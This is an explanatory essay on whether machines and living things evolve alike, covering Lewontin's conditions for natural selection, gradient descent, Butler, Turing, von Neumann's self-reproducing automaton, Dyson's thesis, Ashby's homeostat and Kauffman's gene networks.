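# Whether self-organising machines and living things share evolutionary dynamics

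## What it would mean for machines and living things to evolve alike

In biology, evolution is change in the inherited features of a population from one generation to the next. Natural selection is the part of that change that occurs because some individuals leave more descendants than others. In his 1863 essay "Darwin Among the Machines", the English writer Samuel Butler imagined machines developing much as animals and plants had. Writers and scientists have since said something similar about computer programs and systems that learn from data. Whether they are right depends partly on the machine and partly on how much the two processes must have in common to count as the same.

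Bacteria are an undisputed example of living things that evolve. In 1988 researchers started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain, and each day they move 1% of every population into fresh growth medium. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* cites an analysis of this Long-Term Evolution Experiment in which the bacteria kept improving relative to their ancestor over 50,000 generations, without settling at a maximum.

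A population of computer programs is a less obvious case. Tierra and Avida are two platforms from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes made in computers, robots or chemistry. They fill part of a computer's memory with short programs that copy themselves, sometimes with mistakes. Grimmer (2026) argues in *Direct From Darwin* that such platforms contain real evolution, not just a mathematical approximation of it, and credits them with showing that complex features can build up from simpler ones. A sceptic could answer that people wrote the rules that determine which programs survive.

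A neural network in training is an even harder case. It is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It starts with random weights and no ability, and becomes well suited to its task without any person working out the solution. This looks a lot like adaptation, but nothing in the network needs to copy anything for it to happen.

### Lewontin's three conditions

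Most later discussions start from a test that the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed in *The Units of Selection* (1970). He reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and the differences affect how many offspring individuals leave (selection). He wrote that the population will evolve as long as all three hold.

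For heredity, Lewontin required only a correlation between parents and offspring, which could come from culture as well as from genes. He also did not require scarce resources, since two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The individuals need not be organisms either. Lewontin's example is an experiment in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added one RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants. In the presence of a substance that hinders RNA synthesis, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes; without the substance, both doubled every minute. If molecules in a test tube meet Lewontin's conditions, there seems to be no reason why programs in a computer's memory could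 not.

Lewontin's 1970 wording of the conditions requires fitness itself to be inherited, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this is too strict. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on reproductive success from then on. Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes a population in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents. The two effects can cancel and leave the population unchanged.

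### Fitness, replication and reproduction

Fitness here is the rate at which a type grows in a population, relative to the average. It need not involve health or strength. Suppose half of a population is type A, whose members each leave three offspring, and half is type B, whose members each leave two. The average is 2.5, so A's relative fitness is 1.2 and B's is 0.8. A makes up 60% of the population after one generation and about 69% after two.

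The definition uses a rate because counting offspring is not always enough. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types whose members all split in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, yet A doubles each day while B grows only by a factor of about 1.41, so A comes to dominate. In the laboratory, biologists measure fitness by growing two strains in competition. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* describes putting equal volumes of an evolved strain and a rival with a harmless colour marker into the same medium, waiting 24 hours, counting the colonies of each, and dividing the number of doublings of one by that of the other. One type can also outgrow another by luck, which biologists call drift, so a single competition is weak evidence that one strain is fitter.

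Much of the debate about machines concerns copying. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term replicator for "anything in the universe of which copies are made", a definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). Selection can have a lasting effect on replicators only if the copies also inherit their differences.

Replication makes an exact copy, and reproduction makes a similar one. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Dyson (1997) takes this distinction from his father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, and sums it up by saying that genes replicate but organisms reproduce. A dividing cell copies its DNA almost exactly and produces another cell much like itself.

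Natural selection needs only the looser of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one individual has size 0.75 and leaves three offspring, while another has size 1 and leaves four. The offspring resemble their parents only faintly. Those of the small parent average 0.85, those of the large one average 0.9, and five of the seven differ in size from their parent. The population's average size still rises, from 0.875 to about 0.879, entirely because the larger individual leaves more offspring. This is selection, though the effect is tiny because the heredity is weak.

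A machine therefore does not have to copy itself perfectly to evolve, and perfect copying does not prove that something is evolving. Computers copy files exactly, but selection cannot act on a population of identical files.

### Why the network in training fits badly

The bacteria easily meet Lewontin's conditions. Mutation makes them differ, division passes the differences on, and some types grow faster. The copying programs meet the conditions too, since copying errors supply the variation and the next copy inherits the corrected or corrupted text. The programs depend on the computer to run them, but some biological things, such as viruses, also rely on something else to reproduce them. Godfrey-Smith calls these "scaffolded reproducers," according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

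The network changes by gradient descent: training that repeatedly changes a model's numbers by a small step in the direction that most reduces its error. A toy network with a single weight, *w*, is enough to show the method. The network multiplies its input by *w*; for the input 2 the right answer is 6, so *w* ought to be 3. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The training program computes the slope of the error at that point, which is −16, and applies the rule

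new *w* = old *w* − step size × slope.

With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.1. A real network has many weights, and the program adjusts all of them at each step.

Now try the three conditions on this. At any moment there is one set of weights, so there is no variation. Each version closely resembles the one before, but so does any object that changes slowly. And every version has exactly one successor, so no version leaves more descendants than another. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, separates reproduction, in which existing individuals bring about a new one of the same kind, from growth of the same individual. Training looks like growth. (The line can blur in biology as well: hundreds of quaking aspen trunks may share one root system, and botanists have argued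 for decades over whether to count such stems as many individuals or one.)

Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, give a reason to think this dispute is about more than words. They ask whether the Earth's living things, taken as a single whole, could have evolved by natural selection, and they answer with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose all the children in a class are good at music. Each may have had years of lessons, or the school may admit only children who pass a hard music exam. The lessons would explain how each child became musical, while the exam would explain why the class contains these children and not others. Natural selection explains things in the same way as the exam, which biologists call variational. An explanation of how one thing changed over time is transformational, and on this view repeated change in a single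 individual is not natural selection, however much the individual improves. Hermida and Okasha accept that selection could work on things that never reproduce and only last for different lengths of time, but they still require a population of them.

Their argument applies fairly directly to a network, because training it by gradient descent is like giving it lessons. But there is a serious reply. Grimmer proves that gradient descent, with one particular form of random noise added, follows the course of a lineage within a large asexual population. On that reading, the weights represent the centre of a group of organisms rather than a single organism. The result seems important for the mathematics, but it does not mean that the computer training an ordinary network contains a population. A developer who trains many networks, keeps the best and copies them does have a population, however.

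Order can also arise through self-organisation, in which interactions among parts produce order without a plan, training or selection among competitors. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby built a device, the homeostat, that held several variables steady. When one of them strayed outside its range, the device rewired itself at random until it found a new stable state. Hermida and Okasha note that complex systems unsurprisingly spend more time in stable states than in unstable ones. This doesn't require some systems to reproduce more than others, so a machine has not necessarily evolved just because it is orderly.

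### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that machines and living things share evolutionary dynamics may mean that the same equations describe both, that the same processes operate in both, or that evolution produces the same kinds of outcome in both. Each claim needs different evidence, but people often switch between them when arguing.

The claim about equations is the easiest to support. Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) starts from the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in transmission. In Grimmer's account, Frank obtains a single law that covers natural selection, gradient descent and several other methods of learning. A derivation in which each quantity on one side has a measurable counterpart on the other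 would support such a claim. A quantity with no counterpart would count against it, as would excessive generality, because an equation that fits every kind of change cannot show that two kinds are alike in any interesting way. Grimmer makes roughly this complaint, saying that Frank's law sorts training methods into their parts but does not determine which of them could faithfully simulate evolution. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, cannot do so until Grimmer alters it.

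*Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report on selection in non-living systems, distinguishes searching for the causes of natural selection from searching for the patterns it leaves behind. The causes matter most for the claim that machines and living things evolve by the same processes. An investigator would trace which individuals descend from which, measure how closely they resemble their parents, and check whether the types that spread do so because of their differences. An intervention would provide better evidence, because if the investigator prevented copying errors, adaptation should stop once the existing variation runs out. Improvement that continues in a single individual without competitors counts against the claim.

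The remaining claim concerns outcomes, above all parasites, growing complexity and lasting novelty. Some of these appeared early in computers. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli filled 512 memory cells of a computer in Princeton with random numbers, under rules that let a number reproduce only when certain other numbers were present. According to Dyson, self-copying groups of numbers arose, and so did parasites, which reproduced faster than the more complex groups and stopped evolution until Barricelli changed the rules. The parasites, which he had not put in, are an example of weak emergence, behaviour that follows from the rules but can be discovered only by running the system. Lasting novelty has been much harder to produce. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, observe that many digital systems produce a burst of interesting activity, after which nothing qualitatively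 new happens.

That stalling suggests that some of the three claims can be true without the others. Digital populations can satisfy all of Lewontin's conditions and still not do what life has done, so shared processes do not guarantee shared outcomes. It is also unsafe to infer shared processes from shared outcomes. A trained network is well adapted to its task but did not come from a population, and the workshop report accepts patterns as strong evidence of selection only where they are specific and unambiguous.

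### Clear and marginal cases

The discussion so far has treated "is it Darwinian?" as a question with a yes or a no. Godfrey-Smith thinks that this is a mistake. He calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and he distinguishes paradigm cases, which most biologists would recognise at once, from marginal ones. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of his book, explains three of the scales he uses:

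- *H* is the fidelity of heredity. If it falls too low, improvements dissolve before they can spread.
- *S* is the degree to which differences in reproduction depend on the individuals' own properties and not on their circumstances.
- *C* is the smoothness of the relation between form and fitness. Where it is high, a small change in an individual makes a small change in its fitness.

Paradigm cases score high on all three, and the bacteria in their flasks come close. Copying programs can have very high *H*, since the experimenter sets the error rate, but their *C* is often low, because one altered instruction may stop a program from copying itself.

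Marginal cases are common in biology too. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* reports the view that the cells in one body meet the minimal conditions for natural selection without being a paradigm Darwinian population. Philosophers also disagree about which scales belong on the list. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that competition over reproduction is a core feature of the clear cases, whereas Lewontin's two strains in surplus broth do not compete for anything. Both can be right if Lewontin described the minimum conditions for natural selection and Godfrey-Smith described the clearest cases.

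These scales only partly fit the network in training. Smoothness applies, since gradient descent works best where the error changes gradually with the weights, but *S* does not, because there are no differences in reproduction to measure. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter, has a classification that fits better. It groups together all systems in which successful variants become more common or likelier to last, then divides them by how that happens. In biological evolution, the successful variants reproduce. In trial-and-error learning, something in the brain registers an action's good result and produces similar behaviour later, without the action itself reproducing. The chapter also distinguishes these processes by whether new variation is undirected, whether small improvements can accumulate, and whether successful variants spread by reproducing. Gradient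 descent accumulates small improvements extremely well, but its changes are directed by the slope of the error and do not spread by reproducing.

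## How the idea developed from Samuel Butler to learning machines

Long before gradient descent, the first people to compare machines with living things faced a related difficulty, which is that machines change because people change them. Samuel Butler published his essay as a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler traced all machinery back to the lever, as a biologist might trace animals back to a common ancestor. He saw the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and thought some machines kept useless parts from earlier models, as animals keep rudimentary organs. In his account, usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants.

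Butler admitted that machines depend on people to reproduce, but he was less sure whether this would last. He wrote that the birth of machines would always remain in human hands, then a few lines later that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people would like nothing better. A fertile union between two steam engines seemed remote to him, but he pointed out that machines already helped to make other machines, often of their own kind. He expected people to become the machines' domestic animals, and he closed by calling, perhaps not entirely seriously, for the destruction of every machine.

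Butler rewrote and enlarged the essay in 1865, and he returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country whose people have destroyed their more advanced machines. A writer in the novel argues that machines have a reproductive system even though people have to make them. He points out that red clover needs a bumblebee to carry its pollen, and nobody concludes from this that clover has no reproductive system. He adds that one steam engine does not have to produce another, because different machines make the parts, and putting the parts together is a further stage of the same reproductive process.

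Butler's example of the bee and the clover is a good answer to the objection as stated, and it anticipates what Godfrey-Smith calls scaffolded reproduction. But the bee only carries pollen, whereas an engineer thinks of a better engine and then builds it. Needing help to reproduce is compatible with natural selection in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether having a designer is too, and Butler's example doesn't help answer that.

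The novel also contains a rival view, in which machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. Its defender argues that a rich man who can order a special train is more highly organised than a poor man who cannot. If that is right, people and their equipment evolve as a unit, and machines are not a separate population with their own history. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler regretted that some reviewers had read the machine chapters as an attack on Darwin's theory.

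### Turing's networks and child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, explicitly included the human designer in the comparison. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with largely random connections. In the basic type, each unit receives two signals, each 0 or 1. It sends out 0 if both are 1, and otherwise 1. Such a network does nothing useful at first, so Turing added switches to the connections that let a teacher open some paths and close others, and he compared this to education. He believed a network with enough units could learn to do anything a general-purpose computer can.

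The report also contains Turing's first thoughts on evolution as a search method, according to Taylor and colleagues. Sir Charles Darwin, the director of Turing's laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy essay". It remained unpublished until 1968, 14 years after Turing's death. Teuscher (2002) simulated the networks and trained them with evolutionary methods.

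In 1950 Turing made the parallel with evolution exact. He proposed that programmers should not try to write an adult mind. They should write a much simpler program, like the mind of a child, and teach it. Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing matched the parts of this process with the parts of evolution:

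- The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material.
- Changes to the child machine correspond to mutations.
- The experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

Turing's parallel with evolution covers the search for a good child machine, not the teaching that follows. He thought his process would be faster than evolution because the experimenter need not rely on random mutations. An experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it. Proposing new variants with some knowledge of what is likely to work is called directed variation.

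He taught one such machine a few things himself, but wrote that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He had also noticed that rewards and punishments convey very little information compared with what a machine has to learn. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, each reward or punishment gives the pupil at most one yes-or-no answer.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

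Turing's experimenter had to make every new machine. In the late 1940s the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann asked whether machines could make new machines themselves, and become more complicated as they did so. Everyday experience suggests that they can't, since a factory is usually more complicated than the things it makes. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* describes his aim as a formal account of machines that could survive some mutations and pass them on to their offspring.

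Suppose a machine carries a complete plan of itself and uses that plan to build its offspring. The offspring needs a plan too, so the original plan must include a plan of itself, which must include another, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's solution was to use the plan in two different ways. *From Idea to Reality* explains the design, which has an information tape and three units. The building unit, A, can build any machine that a tape describes. The copying unit, B, duplicates a tape without interpreting it. The control unit, C, tells the other two when to act. Let D be any further machinery that the whole machine carries, and let Φ(X) mean "a tape describing X". Reproduction then goes as follows:

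1. The machine A + B + C + D starts with the tape Φ(A + B + C + D). The tape describes the machinery but not the tape itself.
2. C sets B to work, and B copies the tape symbol by symbol.
3. C sets A to work. A reads the tape as instructions and builds a second A + B + C + D, which has no tape yet.
4. C gives the new machine a copy of the tape. It can now reproduce in the same way.

The regress disappears because the tape never has to describe itself. In the version *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* sets out, A destroys each description it uses, so B has to make enough copies for one to be used up in building, one to go to the offspring and one to stay with the parent.

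The same arrangement makes changes heritable. If an accident alters one symbol in the part of the tape that describes D, the parent's body stays as it was, but its offspring has an altered part, D′, and a tape that describes D′, so the next generation has D′ as well. If the accident damages the parent's own D, the offspring does not inherit the damage, because nothing writes it back onto the tape. An accident to the description of A, B or C will usually produce offspring that cannot reproduce. Dyson notes that without separate inherited instructions, offspring would also inherit the characteristics their parents acquired during life, as the naturalist Lamarck had supposed.

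James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, a few years after von Neumann worked out this scheme. Cells use DNA in the same two ways. Before a cell divides, enzymes copy its DNA letter by letter, whatever the letters mean. At other times, stretches of DNA serve as instructions from which structures called ribosomes build proteins. The copying enzymes correspond to B, and the ribosomes and their helpers correspond roughly to A.

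Agüera y Arcas goes further in *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, claiming that DNA is literally a program. He also lists large differences between cells and computers. A human body has about 300 quintillion ribosomes working at once, all jostled by random molecular motion, while engineers build a computer's logic gates to be 99.99% reliable. The parallel with von Neumann's machine is close for inheritance, but it does little to show that cells resemble computers in other respects.

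Von Neumann worked out the design on paper as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state together, each following the same rule and responding only to its neighbours. He died in 1957 without running it on a computer. His colleague Arthur Burks completed the manuscript, which was published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Agüera y Arcas dates the first successful emulation to 1994. The machine occupied 6,329 cells, its tape was 145,315 cells long, and making one copy took 63 billion time steps.

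Selection doesn't need anything so elaborate. The RNA molecules in Lewontin's example evolve without a building unit, because the enzyme copies the same molecule that varies. Von Neumann wanted more than copying, and added complexity could accumulate in D. He did not design a population of these machines in competition. His automaton has heredity, and variation can enter through errors in the tape, but nothing in it favours one variant over another.

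### How the field divided

According to a count that Taylor and colleagues cite, the idea of running evolution on a computer arose independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s. Barricelli was the first to do substantial experiments. In a 1954 paper, now translated as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026), he argued that Darwin's principle may apply to anything that reproduces and undergoes hereditary changes, including numbers. But from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s, most researchers who used evolution on computers wanted a practical tool for finding good solutions to problems.

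The idea developed into evolutionary computation. In the 1960s the American engineer Lawrence Fogel evolved small abstract machines that predicted the next symbol in a sequence. His program made altered copies of the machines, scored their predictions and kept the machines that predicted best. In Berlin, Ingo Rechenberg put a hinged plate in a wind tunnel, changed the angles of its joints at random, and kept a change if the measured drag fell. This method required no theory of airflow. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, represented candidate solutions as strings of 0s and 1s and combined parts of two strings, in imitation of sexual reproduction. For example, cutting the parents 11001010 and 00111101 after the third digit and swapping the ends gives 11011101 and 00101010.

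Evolutionary computation kept variation, heredity and selection but dropped the struggle for life. Candidates in Holland's scheme do not have to find food or copy themselves. The program copies those that score well on a test the researcher chose. This test is Turing's "judgment of the experimenter" written as a formula, and the process resembles breeding more than natural selection. Butler's machines were selected in much the same way, since they survived by being useful to people.

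Other researchers trained neural networks by correcting their errors. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that adjusted its weights whenever it gave a wrong answer. His method could train only one layer of weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which made it possible to train several layers. It works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce the error.

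This branch kept the network of neuron-like units and the idea of learning from experience from biology, but not populations, reproduction or inheritance. It largely escaped the limit that Turing had found in rewards and punishments. In a network with 1,000 weights, an evolutionary method changes some weights at random and gets back a single number, the new score. Backpropagation calculates 1,000 slopes, one for each weight, with only a few times the computation needed for the score. It mechanically traces a weakness to its cause, as Turing had hoped an intelligent experimenter would. However, the error must change smoothly with the weights, and the program must be able to calculate how. Rechenberg had no such calculation for his wind tunnel, but blind variation still worked there.

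Artificial life became an organised field with a 1987 workshop. The field's founder, Christopher Langton, had come to it from von Neumann's problem. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) places Langton's 1984 self-replicating loops in a third generation, after von Neumann's automaton and Edgar Codd's simplified version. Langton hoped to fill a large area with reproducing colonies and introduce variation into the part of the description that codes for extra machinery (D in von Neumann's scheme).

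The original loops made exact copies, though, so selection had no differences to work on. In later platforms such as Tierra and Avida, copying errors produced such differences within populations.

Artificial life kept the parts of biology that evolutionary computation had dropped, especially organisms that reproduce themselves and compete for space. But its more ambitious experiments had no assigned task, which made it hard to say whether they had succeeded. The boundary between the two fields was never strict. Holland, for instance, also studied how self-replicating systems might arise spontaneously, and published on it in 1976.

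### George Dyson's thesis

By the 1990s, the researchers most interested in lifelike evolution and those most interested in useful learning mostly did different work. In his 1997 book *Darwin Among the Machines*, which takes its title from Butler, George Dyson proposed that evolution and learning would come together in computer networks without anyone arranging it.

His argument starts from his father Freeman Dyson's hypothesis about the origin of life. Every modern organism combines metabolism, the chemistry that keeps it alive, with molecules that carry and replicate instructions. Freeman Dyson suggested that the two had separate origins, with metabolism arising first, in primitive cells that reproduced only roughly, and replicating molecules later, perhaps as parasites on those cells. He thought it easier to imagine two unlikely events happening separately over a long time than happening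 together.

This hypothesis is attractive because two unlikely events could take much less time to arise in sequence than together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that metabolism and replication each have one chance in 100 of arising in any given million years. If both must arise in the same million years, the chance is one in 10,000, and the average wait is 10 billion years. If metabolism can arise first and persist until replication arises, the average wait is 100 million years for each, or 200 million in all. This shorter wait depends on whether a metabolism could persist for so long without replication. Freeman Dyson built a simplified mathematical model in which populations of several thousand molecular units pass from disorder to order with reasonable probability. His son leaves open whether the hypothesis is correct for life on Earth.

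George Dyson then applies the scheme to machines. He treats hardware as the metabolism, since it runs but does not copy itself, and code as the replicator, since computers copy it very easily but it does nothing without them. He describes the history of software as symbiogenesis, the lasting union of simpler individuals into a new, more complex one. Instruction codes combined into subroutines, subroutines combined into languages and operating systems, and the Internet let programs spread across many machines at once.

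Freeman Dyson took the division of living things into two components as evidence that they had two origins. Applying this argument to computers is problematic because engineers planned both of their components. The order of events also differs, since by George Dyson's account the designers of the Princeton computer conceived its instruction codes before the hardware existed. He also reports that the IBM operating system OS/360, which had grown to about two million instructions by the early 1970s, took 5,000 programmer-years to write and debug. He presents this as part of the story of code multiplying and diversifying, but the growth could equally well be explained by a large company employing many programmers.

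Dyson considered the objection that people design and reproduce software. He answered that critics have compared software with the wrong thing, and that a program corresponds to a molecule of DNA, which also relies on a host to copy it. Software's dependence on computers therefore strengthens the analogy, in his view. This is essentially Butler's argument about clover and the bumblebee, and it has the same gap. It explains how something that cannot copy itself may still be a replicator, but it does not address the objection about design, since people write software and nobody wrote DNA.

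Dyson expected a collective intelligence to emerge that included people as well as machines. Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?*, a 1997 review and interview, summarises the prediction as a new intelligence emerging "undirected and unplanned" from the complexity of the network. Fragments of code would replicate and change, and the ones that worked would survive. Salon's reviewer enjoyed the book but found it unclear how routers, telecommunication lines and large amounts of data would become an intelligent species.

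The philosopher Peter Suber made a similar complaint in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*. He admired the history and considered the thesis plausible, but found that Dyson confined it to short reflections at the ends of chapters, with little connection to the chapters' evidence. He called these claims "important if true", and allowed that it might be too early for anyone to argue for them in detail.

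So far, the unplanned part of the prediction has not come true. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, and Agüera y Arcas describes how developers train most such networks by a form of gradient descent, on specialised chips in data centres. A company chooses the network's structure, the data and the measure of error, and pays for the computing. Self-copying code did spread across the Internet as viruses and worms, but none is known to have developed into a general intelligence. Suber had praised Dyson for ignoring the common picture of a stand-alone AI that could converse like a person, but systems that converse fluently have since arrived.

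The idea that intelligence is collective has held up rather better. Developers trained today's language models on text written by enormous numbers of people, much of it from the Internet, so the network did matter, but as a source of text rather than a place where programs evolved. The rest of Dyson's argument is hard to call simply wrong, because he gave no date or measurement that could settle the matter. A defender can always reply that the unplanned intelligence is still coming, which is a good reason to share Suber's frustration.

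Even when training is deliberate, developers don't plan everything a system learns. They choose the training procedure, which sets the weights. Turing expected this in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

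## Order that arises without selection

A machine can also become more orderly without being taught. W. Ross Ashby, the British psychiatrist who built the homeostat, thought this would happen in any isolated machine whose rules stay fixed. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes his argument that systems generally go to equilibrium, and that most of a system's states are not equilibria. A system approaching equilibrium therefore moves from a larger number of states to a smaller number. Ashby called this an act of selection, because the system leaves some states and stays in others.

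A system can settle into order without natural selection. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, even if there are no other marbles for it to compete with. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, which is a state, or cycle of states, that a system settles into from many starting points.

Part of Ashby's argument is certain for any machine with a finite number of states and a fixed rule. Such a machine must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. But it becomes more orderly only if the rule sends different states to the same next state. The hour hand of a clock has 12 positions, and no two lead to the same next position, so someone who doesn't know where the hand started knows no more about where it is after a thousand hours. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook entry on his work, raises the related objection that some chaotic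 systems pass through nearly all their possible states and never reach equilibrium.

So the principle requires a rule that merges states. Friction does this for the marble. Ordinary computer parts do it too, since a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 gives the same output for the other three pairs of inputs.

### How the homeostat worked

In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), Ashby asked whether a machine that strictly obeys fixed laws could still reorganise itself. He thought the nervous system did both, and he used the homeostat to demonstrate that a machine could too. According to the British Library (2016), the homeostat first appears in his notebooks in November 1946, and he built it from military surplus parts. Time's *The Thinking Machine* described it as a black contraption like four storage batteries set in a square, with a small magnet swinging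 over each.

Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes how the position of each magnet controls an electric current, which the unit sends to the other three to push their magnets. Each incoming current first passes through two controls, one that sets its direction and one that sets how much of it gets through. With some settings, all four magnets move to the centre and resist displacement. With others, a small movement grows until the magnets swing to the side.

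Ashby then put a stepping switch in each unit to choose some of these settings. Each switch had 25 positions, whose values he took from a table of random numbers, so the four switches together offered 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved to its next position. The switch kept moving until the magnet came back.

In one test, Ashby let a single unit feed back into itself, then reversed a connection by hand. The magnet became unstable, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. He reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before a fourth held. In another test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he designed the machine. The homeostat reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in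 place but became unstable when he removed it.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an aeroplane's autopilot. If a mechanic connects the autopilot to the wing controls backwards, it will make every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until the deviation triggered its switches.

The homeostat adapts without a population, but only weakly. Ashby defined trial and error as a process in which each new trial is merely different from the last, not better. Suppose a machine has 20 variables, and a random setting has an even chance of steadying each one. If all 20 must be steadied at once, each trial has a one in 2²⁰ chance of success, or about one in a million. If the machine could keep each success and retry only the rest, it would need about six rounds on average. Unlike natural selection, the homeostat's basic procedure can't accumulate partial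 successes in this way.

Ashby did not think that the homeostat organised itself in the strict sense. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), explains that the homeostat's new behaviour came from the random resetting, not from an inner power to change. Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule that turns a system's present state into its next one. If something outside the system changes this rule, the system has not organised itself. If the system's own state changes it, the change was already part of the full rule. This argument seems right, but it counts only against self-organisation as a change of rule. Interactions among parts can still produce order while the rule stays the same.

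### Kauffman's switching networks

In 1969 the biologist Stuart Kauffman used networks of switches to model how genes control one another. In the model, each gene is either on (1) or off (0), and its next state depends on the current states of certain other genes. All the genes update at the same time.

Three genes are enough to show how this works. A comes on if B and C are both on. B comes on if A or C is on, and C comes on if A or B is on, where "or" includes both. In the state 110, for example, A and B are on and C is off. A needs both B and C, so it goes off. B and C each need only A, so both are on at the next step, which gives 011. The same procedure for all eight states gives:

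| State now (ABC) | Next state | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 010 | alternates between 001 and 010 |
| 010 | 001 | alternates between 001 and 010 |
| 011 | 111 | 111 |
| 100 | 011 | 111 |
| 101 | 011 | 111 |
| 110 | 011 | 111 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 |

The network has three attractors: 000 alone, the pair 001 and 010, and 111, which four other states lead to. If the network starts at random, it can be in any of eight states. After one step it can be in only five, because no state leads to 100, 101 or 110. After two steps it can be in only four, and the chance that it is in 111 has risen from one in eight to five in eight. The attractors also differ in how well they withstand disturbance. The network returns to 111 after any one gene in that state is switched off, but it never returns to 000 after any one gene is switched on.

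Kauffman equated attractors with cell types, as *Random Boolean Networks* (2007) explains. A nerve cell and a liver cell carry essentially the same genes, but different genes are active in each. In Kauffman's view, the two cells are different attractors of one network, so the body does not need separate instructions for each type.

Kauffman went on to study large networks in which each of *N* genes takes inputs from *K* others, with the wiring and the rules chosen at random. The network's behaviour depends on how far a disturbance spreads. Under random rules, a change in one input has an even chance of changing a gene's next state. Each gene sends its output to *K* others on average, so one change causes about *K*/2 changes at the next step. Disturbances die out and the network freezes when *K* is below 2, but they multiply and make its behaviour chaotic when *K* is above 2. Kauffman concentrated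 on the critical boundary, *K* = 2, where one change causes one other on average.

He found that the average number of attractors in these critical networks grew as the square root of *N*. A network of 10,000 genes would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states but only about 100 attractors. This was exciting because the number of cell types in real organisms appeared to follow the same law, even though nobody had selected the networks for anything.

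But that count was too low, and researchers kept raising it, as Fink and Sheldon (2023) describe in *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential*. A complete count for networks of up to 32 genes suggested that the number of attractors grows in proportion to *N*. Kauffman and a colleague later found evidence of faster growth. Samuelsson and Troein then proved, in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, that the average number grows faster than any power of *N*. The early estimates had relied on random samples of starting states, which easily miss an attractor that only a few states lead to.

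Fink and Sheldon determined how fast the number of attractors grows in a simpler critical network, in which each gene has one input. Such a network consists of loops with branching trees attached, and only the genes in the loops affect the number of attractors. The average number grows as (2/√e)^*N*, so each extra gene multiplies it by about 1.21. They expect exponential growth for *K* = 2 as well, if all critical networks behave alike, but have not proved it.

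The average number of attractors per network can be misleading. A network with *m* genes in loops has at most 2^*m* attractors. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of networks have 10 genes in loops and 10% have 30. The first group can have at most 1,024 attractors each, but the second can have more than a billion each, which can raise the overall average to about 107 million. Fink and Sheldon found that rare networks of this second kind dominate their result.

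The corrections remove the numerical match with cell types, which was the most striking evidence for Kauffman's biological claim. They weaken the idea that random networks produce order much less, because even 1.21^*N* is a tiny fraction of the 2^*N* possible states when *N* is large. It is harder to say whether real cells get much of their order this way, since real gene networks are not wired at random.

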